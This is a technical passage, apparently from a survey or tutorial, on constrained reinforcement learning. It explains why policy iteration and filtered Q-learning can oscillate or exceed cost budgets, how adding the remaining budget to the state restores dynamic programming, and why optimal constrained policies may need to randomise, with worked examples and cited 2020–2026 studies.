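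The same thing can happen when the agent has a choice in only one state, if it can return to that state. In their 2021 workshop paper *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki construct a corridor of four cells, with a failure cell at the left end and a goal at the right end. In the left middle cell, the agent chooses to move left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. In the right middle cell it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the left middle cell. Every step has a reward of −1, so shorter runs earn more total reward, even if they end in failure. The probability of failure must not exceed 0.85.

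Moving left always gives the higher return, so the agent should move left if the limit permits. To check this, policy iteration estimates the failure probability of each action under the assumption that the agent takes it once and then follows the current policy:

| Current policy | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 0.82 | 0.59 | always left |
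| always left | 0.89 | 0.73 | always right |

Under the policy "always right", the failure probability is 0.59, so moving left once gives $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.59 \approx 0.82$, which is within the limit. But a policy that moves left once also moves left on every later return to the cell. Its true failure probability $f$ satisfies $f = 0.7 + 0.21f$, so $f \approx 0.89$, which exceeds the limit. In the next round, the algorithm detects the violation and switches back to "always right", under which moving left again appears to be within the limit. Visits to the same cell conflict because each uses up part of the same allowance.

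Lee and colleagues stop the oscillation with recursive constraints. Once an action fails the check, it remains forbidden, so the corridor agent settles on moving right. Early estimates are often wrong, and a permanent ban based on one could do lasting harm. The practical version of the algorithm therefore checks the probability of failing within one step, then within two, and so on up to a fixed horizon, instead of accumulating bans over training rounds. An action must pass every check, so the permitted set can only shrink as the horizon grows, and it eventually stops changing.

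Lee and colleagues tested this in a grid world with a cliff, where half of all moves go in a random direction. For a wide range of failure-probability limits around 0.8, ordinary value iteration with a cost check produced policies that exceeded the limit even though their estimated failure probability was within it, and its values did not converge. With recursive constraints, there were no such violations and the values converged. The evidence comes from one small environment, and Lee and colleagues describe further experiments and theory as ongoing.

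However, stability can greatly reduce the reward. In the two-state problem, the algorithm switches both states to the risky action in the first round, and both fail the check in the second. If the bans are permanent, the algorithm then stays with the safe action everywhere and earns 0.

Chang uses a stricter check that makes simultaneous changes safe. His problem requires the expected cost from every state to be no higher than that of a given threshold policy. Starting from a policy $\pi$ that meets this requirement, a state may switch to action $a$ only if

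$$c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_c^{\pi}(s') \;\le\; V_c^{\pi}(s),$$

so that the switch does not raise the expected cost from that state. If every change passes this check, the combined policy costs no more than $\pi$ from any state, by the same monotonicity that makes ordinary policy iteration work. The permitted set is now a rectangle, but the threshold policy determines which one. If it takes the risky action in $s_2$ only, the check never allows that action in $s_1$, and the value stays at 3.

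Chang also considers letting states use their slack, which is the threshold policy's cost from a state minus the current policy's. The check then permits an extra cost of $(1-\gamma)$ times the slack at each step. This is safe if all states have the same slack $m$, since the extra costs add up to at most $m$. Chang also states the result for slack that varies between states, but it can fail in that case.

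Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and both the current policy and the threshold policy have zero cost from state $x$. Another action at $x$ leads to state $y$ at zero immediate cost. From $y$, the current policy has zero cost, while the threshold policy incurs a cost of 1 per step forever, for a discounted total of 2. The slack is therefore 0 at $x$ and 2 at $y$, so the policy at $y$ may switch to the action with cost 1. Moving from $x$ to $y$ also passes the check, because the check uses the current policy's zero cost from $y$. When both changes are made together, the cost from $x$ becomes $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which exceeds the threshold of 0.

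### Changing one state at a time

To avoid violations caused by simultaneous changes, the algorithm can change the policy at one state, recompute the costs, and then consider the next state. No update can then exceed the budget, but the algorithm can get stuck.

If the algorithm starts with the risky action only in $s_2$, the reward is 3. Switching $s_1$ to the risky action would raise the cost to 1, which exceeds the budget. Switching $s_2$ to the safe action would reduce the reward to 0. No single change stays within the budget and increases the reward, so the algorithm stops at 3, although taking the risky action only in $s_1$ would give 5. From the safe policy, the algorithm reaches 5 if it updates $s_1$ first, but stops at 3 if it updates $s_2$ first.

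This algorithm can still get stuck when actions are randomised. On the line $p_1 + p_2 = 1$, raising either probability alone exceeds the budget and lowering either alone loses reward, so the algorithm cannot improve on any point on the line. Changing both probabilities together can increase the reward, even in small steps. Raising $p_1$ by 0.01 and lowering $p_2$ by 0.01 gains $0.05 - 0.03 = 0.02$ and leaves the cost unchanged.

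Without constraints, policy iteration cannot get stuck like this, because a policy that no single change can improve is already optimal. Chang knows of no method that improves a policy step by step from one particular starting state until it reaches the constrained optimum, and he attributes the difficulty to the states' dependence on one another. His own algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local optimum.

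In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) constrain the agent with obligations written as logical formulas, for instance that it must reach a target with at least a given probability. Their algorithm visits the states in turn, filters the actions by the probability of meeting the requirement, and switches to a new action only if the value improves. They claim that it converges to a local optimum.

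In one experiment, a robot moves through six states and must reach a target state with probability at least 0.3. The algorithm started from a policy worth 14.64 and stopped at one worth 26.03, but an exhaustive search found one worth 78.71. The starting policy differed from that optimum in only one state, but the algorithm considered a different state first and improved the policy there.

Makarova and Abbas also let the algorithm sometimes pick a random permitted action, which can free it from a local optimum. With a second, more demanding requirement, the algorithm found the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs at the best setting. With unlimited time, such a search eventually visits a global optimum, but they concede this is little better than brute force.

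### Imposing the budget in every state

Another repair replaces the shared budget with a limit of 0.5 on the expected cost from each state. This makes the choices in the two-state problem independent. A deterministic policy must take the safe action in both states and earns 0. A randomised policy can take the risky action with probability 0.5 in each state and earns $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 4$. Both values are below the optimum of 5 because half of the budget is now reserved for $s_2$, where it earns less.

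State-wise Lagrange multipliers implement this repair by giving each state its own price per unit of cost. The price rises as long as the expected cost from that state exceeds the budget. It settles at 10 in $s_1$ and 6 in $s_2$, where the risky action is worth exactly as much as the safe one and the policy can mix them. With one price for both states, anywhere between 6 and 10, the risky action would pay only in $s_1$. (A later section explains why a shared price does not always identify the optimal policy.)

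When the budget applies separately to each starting state and each policy decision affects only one starting state, as here, dynamic programming with such checks may produce policies that earn too little, but they never exceed the budget. If the cost from each start is at most 0.5, the average is at most 0.5 too.

Solving each state separately does not work in general. In Haviv's example, each action at $y$ satisfies the limit on its own, so the Lagrange multiplier at $y$ is zero. The algorithm then makes the same mistake as backward induction and returns a policy that exceeds the limit when started from $x$. Enforcing the limit at $x$ as well would mean revising the decision at $y$, so the two states would have to be solved together. The method fails in the corridor example for the same reason. Lee and colleagues impose the limit in every state, but the failure probability from a state depends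 on what the policy does later.

The algorithm of Makarova and Abbas can err in both directions. The requirement applies to the initial state, but the filter applies the same probability threshold to each state that can still reach the target, which can be too strict. In the six-state experiment, the optimal policy reaches the target from the initial state with probability 0.5, but never reaches it from the one state where it differs from the starting policy. Requiring a probability of at least 0.3 from that state would reject the change that leads to the optimum.

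The filter can also be too lenient, although the convergence proof assumes that it preserves the requirement. Suppose the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.4, and the process moves from the start to a state $u$ with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. The agent must then succeed from $u$ with probability at least 0.8. But the filter accepts an action at $u$ that succeeds with probability 0.4, which makes the probability of success from the start only 0.2.

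### Q-learning with a filter on the actions

Q-learning is a version of value iteration that learns from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. To add a constraint, many methods also learn a cost critic, an estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ of the expected cost that follows an action. The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q$ among those whose $Q_c$ is within a limit.

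In the two-state problem, no single limit on $Q_c$ gives the optimal policy, even if both estimates are perfect. The risky action has $Q_c = 1$ in both states. If the limit is below 1, the filter removes that action from both states and the policy earns 0, while a limit of 1 or more removes nothing and the policy incurs a cost of 1.

Filtering does work when the permitted actions in a state do not depend on the policy. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, show that it then matters when the filter applies. In their example, the best route earns 3 but passes through an unsafe state. Ordinary Q-learning heads for that route. If the filter applies only after learning, the agent discovers too late that the route is closed and has to take a detour worth 1. Kalweit and colleagues apply the filter inside the update as well:

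$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S(s')} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $S(s')$ is the set of safe actions in the next state. The agent then learns in advance that the route is worth less and takes another, worth 2.

To limit costs over several steps, such as the number of lane changes within ten seconds of driving, Kalweit and colleagues estimate the total over a fixed number of steps under the current policy. The set of safe actions now depends on the policy. They state that policy iteration with such constraints converges to the optimal deterministic policy, but their proof counts an action as safe only if it leads to no violations.

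With a limit of zero, separate choices can be combined safely. No violation ever occurs if every action the new policy takes rules out an immediate violation and leads only to states where its actions do the same. With a positive limit, combining separate choices can fail, as it does in the corridor. Over ten steps, the estimates for moving left are still about 0.82 and 0.89, on either side of 0.85, and the policy oscillates. Lee and colleagues mention *Deep Constrained Q-learning* among earlier preprints whose examples did not show this instability. They add that suitable training settings can disguise it as ordinary noise, particularly with neural networks.

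The filter also breaks the contraction property that makes ordinary value iteration converge, because a tiny difference in $Q_c$ can determine whether the filter allows an action. If the limit is 1 and the estimate of $Q_c$ for the risky action in $s_1$ rises from 0.999 to 1.001, the value of $s_1$ drops from 10 to 0.

Some recent work avoids the problem by requiring safety in every run instead of limiting a total. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) studies filters that override an action if it might make failure unavoidable. Whether an action carries that risk depends on the state, not on how the policy uses a budget elsewhere. If the filter is permissive enough, learning with it still reaches the best possible performance in the long run.

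Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, also choose the most rewarding action among those that pass a learned safety test. They replace the sum of costs with the lowest safety level during the run, which is negative if the run ever becomes unsafe. They argue that the sign of this minimum is easier to learn than the value of a long sum, and they ran the method on a robot arm in a cluttered cabinet. However, their formal constraint is on the expected minimum, which still averages over runs. If transitions are random, runs with a comfortable safety margin can offset runs that become unsafe.

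Learning errors make the filter even less reliable. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which covers learning from a fixed dataset, points out that a reward estimate only has to rank the actions correctly, but a cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares it with a budget. If the cost estimate is too low, an unsafe policy can look admissible. The method trains several cost critics and uses an upper confidence bound, which is stricter where the critics disagree and leaves fewer policies to choose from.

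*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) takes the opposite approach to disagreement. When a proposed action $u^0$ falls short of a safety condition $a^\top u \ge c$, the method changes it to

$$u^* = u^0 + \frac{c - a^\top u^0}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; a,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and $\lambda$ is the penalty for missing the condition. If $\lVert a\rVert = \lambda = 1$, the correction closes the whole gap at $\sigma = 0$ but only half of it at $\sigma = 1$. The condition is thus weakest where the critics are least certain, which keeps the correction solvable but offers less protection in unfamiliar situations.

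*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action's predicted cost with the remaining budget. Its main variant makes actions less likely when their predicted cost seems too high, but does not exclude them, because strict filtering is sensitive to errors in the cost critic. Tracking the remaining budget prevents the agent from treating the full budget as available at every step. But in the two-state problem, the agent has incurred no cost when it chooses an action, so the remaining budget is 0.5 in both states and a strict filter rejects the risky action in both. The optimal policy can take that action in $s_1$ only because it incurs no cost in runs that start in $s_2$, and the remaining budget in the current run does not reflect this.

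## Restoring dynamic programming by adding the remaining budget to the state

In Haviv's example, the best action at $y$ is $a$ under a limit of 0.05 and $b$ under a limit of 0.125, wherever the process started. The state and the limit that applies from there onward together determine the best action. Dynamic programming can therefore work on pairs of a state and a budget, provided there is a rule for how the budget changes at each step. For an almost-sure constraint, the rule is to subtract each cost as it occurs. An expected constraint needs a different rule, because the branches that a run does not take also use up budget.

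### Subtracting costs as they occur

Suppose the discounted cost of every run must stay within $b$. If the first step costs $c_0$, then

$$c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots \le b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \cdots \le \frac{b - c_0}{\gamma}.$$

The inequality on the right has the same form as the original constraint, but it starts one step later and its budget is $b' = (b - c_0)/\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ is necessary because discounting now starts from the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 10, a step with cost 1 leaves the budget at exactly 10, so the process can incur a cost of 1 at every step forever without violating the constraint. A step with zero cost raises the budget to about 11.1, and a step with cost 2 lowers it to about 8.9.

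If costs are never negative, a negative budget means that the run has already broken the limit. Setting $V(s,b) = -\infty$ for $b < 0$ gives

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V\Big(s', \frac{b - c(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big) \Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs $(s,b)$. Two runs that reach the same $s$ after different costs are now in different states, so the policy can choose different actions for them. The values now account for the constraint, and some deterministic policy is again optimal from every pair for which the limit can be met. Expressed in terms of the original states alone, that policy would need memory, because $b$ depends on the costs so far.

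Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, derived this equation for general state spaces, minimising a loss instead of maximising a reward. He first added the accumulated cost to the state. This removes the constraint, but the equation then depends on time because a cost at step $t$ is weighted by $\gamma^t$. Switching to the rescaled remaining budget removes the time dependence. The method also works if the cost and the main objective have different discount factors.

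Piunovskiy applies the method to a server that is either free or busy. A customer who arrives while it is busy is lost, which incurs a penalty. In each period, the controller can pay a fixed cost to use a faster mode, which makes the server more likely to finish the current job. If the undiscounted total of these payments must stay within a budget in every run, the only optimal policy is to use the faster mode whenever the server is busy and the budget still covers the payment. Saving the budget doesn't help, because using the faster mode later prevents no more losses than using it now, and later losses count for less.

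The queue suits an almost-sure constraint because the controller decides how much to spend in each period. Piunovskiy warns that when chance determines the costs, often no policy is admissible. Chain 1 in Haviv's example is such a case, and adding a budget to the state does not help there.

### Sauté RL and its successors

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) used the same update to train neural networks. ("Sauté" stands for "safety augmented".) The method is a wrapper around the simulated environment that adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes and, once the budget is negative, replaces the usual task cost with a large number $n$. The training algorithm stays the same.

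For any finite penalty $n$, the enlarged problem satisfies a Bellman equation, and as $n$ grows its optimal values converge to those for an infinite penalty. If the optimal policy for the infinite penalty has a finite expected cost, it solves the almost-sure problem. A finite penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a policy may still gain by accepting a small probability of exceeding the budget.

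Sootla and colleagues tested the wrapper on a pendulum, a double pendulum, a robot arm and a navigation task from the Safety Gym benchmark. They trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated the policies on 100 test runs (25 for one slower method). They compared the wrapper with Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty on the cost during training, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which builds the constraint into each policy update. Both constrain only the expected cost, which is an easier problem.

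On the pendulum, with a budget of 30, three standard training algorithms with the wrapper stayed within the budget in all test runs, while their Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some runs. In Safety Gym, with a budget of 20, a few runs with the wrapper exceeded the budget, while the other methods regularly exceeded it. Most runs with the wrapper performed as well as the Lagrangian runs, but in a few the agent avoided danger and did worse at the task as a result, which lowered the average.

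Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability one, a claim that a finite test cannot establish. A policy that exceeds the budget in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a violation.

Sootla and colleagues also removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty. The double-pendulum policy then became too cautious, leaving part of the budget unused and performing much worse. On the single pendulum, this change did little harm, because all test runs started near the same position and had similar budgets left at any given time. Raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but some violations returned at values of 10,000 and more, which they attribute to numerical problems.

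Since the budget is an input, one policy can be used with several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except that some runs exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 reduced these violations. The method does not prevent violations during training, and Sootla and colleagues did not test it with several constraints.

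Later work has replaced the near-infinite penalty with milder ones. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) limits the expected excess, the average amount by which runs exceed the budget. Requiring an expected excess of zero would be an almost-sure constraint, so allowing a small excess relaxes that constraint slightly. The policy observes the cost so far, rescaled at each step as above, because further cost adds to the excess only once the budget is used up.

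Their agent outperformed all the methods they compared it with on sixteen navigation tasks in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, and matched or outperformed them on six velocity tasks. On one navigation task, they also trained a variant with an ordinary expected constraint. Its average cost was slightly below the budget, but individual runs often exceeded it, sometimes by more than a factor of two. Limiting the excess made such runs rarer and reduced the reward only slightly.

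Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply the idea to long-run averages. They add the cumulative violation to the state, and surpluses reduce it. The penalty grows with this variable, but each further unit of violation adds at most a fixed amount to the penalty, so rewards stay bounded. They prove that, with high probability, both the total violation and the total shortfall in reward after $T$ steps grow roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, so their per-step averages tend to zero.

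That result requires a process in which every state that can recur is reachable from every other, which lets the policy make up for earlier violations. In Haviv's example, a run that enters chain 1 can never make up for them.

### Assigning a budget to each possible next state

Subtraction fails when the constraint is on an expectation. In the two-state problem of the previous section, it leaves a budget of 0.5 in both states, which is too little for the risky action in either. The optimal policy needs a budget of 1 in $s_1$ and 0 in $s_2$. These budgets average to 0.5, so the agent could use them if it were allowed to divide the budget unequally between the states.

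In general, let $V(s,b)$ be the highest expected reward from $s$ among policies whose expected cost from $s$ is at most $b$, or $-\infty$ if there is no such policy. Along with an action $a$, the agent now chooses a budget $b'(s')$ for each possible next state $s'$, and from $s'$ onward it follows a policy whose expected cost is at most $b'(s')$. The total expected cost from $s$ is then at most

$$c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b'(s'),$$

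so the agent may choose any budgets for which this sum is at most $b$. This leads to the recursion

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a,\;b'} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V\big(s', b'(s')\big) \;:\; c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b'(s') \le b \Big\}.$$

The recursion covers every admissible policy that starts with a definite action. For any such policy, the agent can meet the condition by setting $b'(s')$ to the policy's expected cost from $s'$. Once these budgets are fixed, each next state has its own, so the agent can find the best policy for each one separately. Bellman's principle therefore holds for pairs of state and budget, meaning that an optimal policy from $(s,b)$ must be optimal from every pair $(s', b'(s'))$ that it reaches.

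If the policy may randomise, the agent chooses a probability for each action and a budget for each pair of action and next state. The condition then only has to hold on average over the actions. The next section explains when randomising increases the reward.

The subtraction rule is a special case in which every next state gets the same budget, $(b - c(s,a))/\gamma$, which uses up $b$ exactly. An almost-sure constraint always requires this equal division, because low costs in one run can't offset high costs in another. An expected constraint lets the agent give some next states more budget than others.

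For long-run averages, the cost of a single step does not matter and there is no discounting, so the condition reduces to

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b'(s') \le b.$$

At Haviv's $x$, this is $0.5\, b'(\text{chain 1}) + 0.5\, b'(y) \le 0.125$. Chain 1 needs a budget of at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.05 for $y$. For a policy that does not randomise, the value at $y$ is

$$V(y,b) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } b < 0.05, \\ 10 & \text{if } 0.05 \le b < 0.1, \\ 20 & \text{if } b \ge 0.1. \end{cases}$$

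With a budget of 0.05, the best action is $a$, and the value at $x$ is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

Chong and colleagues obtained the same 0.05 from the costs of a policy they already knew to be optimal. The recursion does not need that policy, because it computes the best decision at $y$ for every possible budget and then, at $x$, determines which budget $y$ receives. In the rover example, it would compute the best route after each sensor reading for every budget, and then find that the best way to divide the budget of 5 is to allow 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "not rocky" one.

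The recursion also explains how Carpentier and colleagues restore time consistency for the dam. The state consists of the water level and the required probability of ending with enough water. If wet and dry first periods are equally likely and the overall requirement is 0.9, the operator can require 0.97 after a wet period and 0.83 after a dry one, because these average to 0.9. An operator who solves the problem again after a dry period, using 0.83 instead of 0.9, has no reason to change the plan.

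### Where the recursion came from

Piunovskiy and Mao (2000) had already applied dynamic programming to expected constraints in *Constrained Markovian decision processes*, but with a different enlarged state. As Piunovskiy describes it, their state is the probability distribution over the original states together with the remaining budget, and each action sets the probabilities of the original actions in every original state at once.

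Such a distribution changes predictably, so the expected cost of each step is known and can again be subtracted from the remaining budget. In the two-state problem, the agent would choose both probabilities of the risky action at once and could keep their sum from exceeding 1. However, a problem with twenty states requires nineteen continuous variables for the distribution alone.

In *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control* (2004), Chen and Blankenship introduced the version in which the agent picks an action and the budgets for the next states. They proved that its update is a contraction, as in ordinary value iteration. Their numerical examples are about maintaining an error-prone system with two states. Piunovskiy thinks the two approaches take almost the same amount of computation, with Chen and Blankenship's perhaps taking slightly less.

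Piunovskiy also solves his queue under an expected constraint. Unlike the almost-sure case, which has only one optimal policy, this case has a range of optimal probabilities for the faster mode if the payments and losses have the same discount factor, because a unit of budget then reduces the expected loss by the same amount whenever the controller spends it.

Researchers in other fields also had to add the remaining budget to the state. *Weak Dynamic Programming for Generalized State Constraints* (2011), which studies control in continuous time, notes that dynamic programming cannot handle an expectation constraint if the constraint's level stays fixed. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015), also by Chow and Pavone, replaces the expected cost with a risk measure. The decision-maker again chooses both an action and the limits that will apply at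 the next stage.

A designer can avoid budgets that change from step to step by fixing a separate limit for each state in advance. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) requires the expected future cost to stay within the current state's limit after every possible history. A low expected cost on one branch then can't make up for exceeding the limit on another. But the designer has to choose all the limits, and in the two-state problem a poor choice would rule out the optimal policy.

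### What the larger state costs

The budget is a continuous variable, so a computer usually has to restrict it to a grid. With 100 budget levels, there are 100 copies of every original state, and with three constraints there are a million. The expected constraint also multiplies the choices, because each possible next state must be assigned a budget level. If an action has three possible next states, there are a million possible assignments, although many of them exceed the budget. McMahan's approximation algorithm, described in a later section, avoids trying them all.

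Rounding the budget to the grid introduces an error. For the subtraction rule, suppose each update changes the budget by at most $\delta$ through rounding. An error at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t \delta$ in terms of the original budget, so a run can exceed the limit by at most

$$\gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \cdots = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 0.09. Always rounding down avoids excess but can make a solvable problem look impossible. In Haviv's example with budgets in multiples of 0.02, the largest budget that $y$ can receive is 0.04, so neither action is admissible.

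Longer runs need finer grids because rounding error accumulates. Yu and colleagues use a spacing of $1/\sqrt{T}$ to keep this error within their guarantee, which gives up to $4T^{3/2} + 1$ levels. Their simulations run for 32,000 steps, so the grid could have about 23 million levels.

A larger state space does not necessarily require more data, though. If the cost function is known, the learner can compute how the budget changes and only has to estimate the original transition probabilities. Yu and colleagues use every visit to a state for this estimate, whatever the budget was at the time. This advantage applies to tables of states and actions, but a neural network still has to learn how the best action varies with the budget, and Sootla and colleagues expect the extra dimensions to make training less efficient.

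The algorithm must also know which budgets are feasible. The smallest feasible budget $m(s)$ in each state satisfies

$$m(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{s'} m(s') \Big\} \quad\text{or}\quad m(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, m(s') \Big\}.$$

The equation with the maximum, which is taken over all next states that have positive probability, is for an almost-sure constraint, and the equation with the average is for an expected constraint. Both are ordinary dynamic programming problems on the original states, so an algorithm can solve them before it uses any rewards. The budgets they require can differ greatly. For example, driving through tunnel A without a sensor reading requires a budget of 5 under the expected constraint and 10 under the almost-sure constraint.

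Knowing the feasible budgets also lets us filter actions correctly. Under an almost-sure constraint, an action is admissible at $(s,b)$ exactly when the budget it leaves is at least $m(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. Admissibility depends on $(s,b)$ and not on the current policy, so the oscillations described in the previous section cannot occur. Piunovskiy shows that the Bellman update is a contraction on the set of feasible pairs if the one-step losses are bounded.

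A learning system has to estimate this set from experience. Sauté RL does not compute it separately, so the agent discovers infeasible pairs by running out of budget during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which covers learning from a fixed dataset, instead defines the set of feasible pairs explicitly and restricts the policy accordingly. It also lets the initial budget depend on the starting state, as the two-state problem requires.

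### Limits on the probability of failure

Safety requirements often limit a probability instead of a total cost. A joint chance constraint requires the process to stay within a safe set of states for the whole run with at least a given probability. The current state does not show whether the run has already left the safe set, so the state needs an additional variable to record this, even before any budget is added.

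Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, treat runs without a fixed end. They add one variable that stays at 1 until the run first leaves the safe set, and another, $\psi_t$, that is 1 only at the step when this happens. The sum of $\psi_t$ over a run is 1 if the run ever fails and 0 otherwise, so the constraint becomes

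$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \psi_t\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted probability of failure. A further variable stores $\gamma^t$, because the operating cost is discounted and the failure probability is not.

The result is an MDP with a constraint on an expectation, so the failure budget still has to be divided among branches. One could assign a permitted failure probability to each next state, as in the dam example, and Piunovskiy describes a dynamic program of this kind by Chen and Blankenship. Cordiano and colleagues instead use a Lagrange multiplier, which keeps the budget out of the state but requires a search for the multiplier's right value.

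They claim that their algorithm converges to a deterministic policy on the enlarged state that is both optimal and admissible. This can hold only under conditions that exclude some simple problems. Suppose the only choice is between a low-cost action that always leaves the safe set and a high-cost action that never does. The best policy then takes the low-cost action with probability $\varepsilon$.

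Over an unlimited run, a process with a 0.1% risk of failure at every step is certain to fail eventually, so the risk has to shrink over time. Engineers often assume bounded disturbances for this reason. Cordiano and colleagues show that this assumption can be unnecessary if the controller drives the expected squared distance from a safe point towards zero at an exponential rate.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, study runs of fixed length and describe a side effect of the usual objective, which minimises expected cost over all runs. Suppose one action costs nothing and always fails, while another costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses between them with equal probability. In half of all runs, it therefore takes the action that always fails,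 because doing so lowers the expected cost. Schmid and colleagues argue that the cost of a failed run is often irrelevant, as with the battery use of a crashed drone, so they minimise only the cost of successful runs.

The controller must know at the end of a run how much the run has cost, so the state includes the accumulated cost. Schmid and colleagues then solve the problem by dynamic programming for a fixed multiplier and adjust the multiplier until the success probability meets the required level. In their example, a simulated robot moving in a plane has 15 steps to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. A grid of 50 by 50 positions and 225 cost levels gives 562,500 states, compared with 2,500 without the cost. They prove that the grid lowers the true probability of safety by at most an amount proportional to the spacing between positions.

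They compared this method with the usual objective and with reinforcement learning in four environments, each with a required success probability of 0.6. The table gives the average cost of successful runs, estimated from 1,000 simulated runs per policy.

| Environment | Usual objective, dynamic programming | New objective, dynamic programming | New objective, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
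| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

With dynamic programming, the new objective reduced the energy used in successful runs in all four environments. Average energy use over all runs rose because the robot no longer saved energy by abandoning the task and staying near the start. Reinforcement learning did better than dynamic programming only in the simplest environment. In the environment with a slit, it never learned to use the shortcut, and Schmid and colleagues suspect that it had settled on a local optimum. They tuned it to a success probability of only about 0.6, so small differences in energy use may partly reflect different levels of safety.

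Dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of the multiplier, and the search needs several values. Reinforcement learning took 91 to 132 minutes in total. But a robot with two position variables is well suited to a grid. With six state variables at the same resolution, the grid would have about 3.5 trillion states, and Schmid and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning for problems of that size.

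## Why an optimal policy may have to randomise

A limit on expected cost can make it worthwhile to choose at random, even in a problem with only one decision. Suppose an agent can work fast, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or slowly, for a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The budget is 0.4. The only admissible deterministic choice is to work slowly, which earns 4 and leaves the whole budget unused. If the agent instead works fast with probability $p$, then

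$$V_r = 10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p, \qquad V_c = p.$$

The budget allows any $p$ up to 0.4, so the best policy works fast with probability 0.4 and earns 6.4.

Without the budget, randomising would not help, because always working fast would earn 10. The budget makes that policy inadmissible, but mixing an inadmissible action with an admissible one can give an admissible policy that earns more than the admissible action alone.

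The recursion in the previous section shows the same gain. Without randomising, the value is 4 for every budget from 0 to just below 1, and jumps to 10 at a budget of 1. A randomising agent can assign a budget of 1 to working fast and a budget of 0 to working slowly, as long as the average stays within $b$. The value then rises along the straight line $4 + 6b$ instead of jumping.

The gain exists only because the constraint applies to the expected cost. In 40% of runs the agent incurs a cost of 1, which is 2.5 times the budget. An almost-sure constraint with the same budget would rule out working fast altogether, and the agent would earn 4.

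### Occupancy measures and the linear program

With many states, it is easier to find the best randomised policy by asking how much time a policy spends on each pair of state and action. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

where the probabilities are those under $\pi$ and the starting distribution $\mu$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1. There is also a reading without discounting, which Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, mention in their survey of earlier work. If the process stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that $(s,a)$ is the last pair before it stops.

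The expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these entries:

$$V_r^{\pi}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad V_c^{\pi}(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both are therefore linear in the occupancy measure, but usually not in the policy's action probabilities, because an action also affects how often the process later visits each state.

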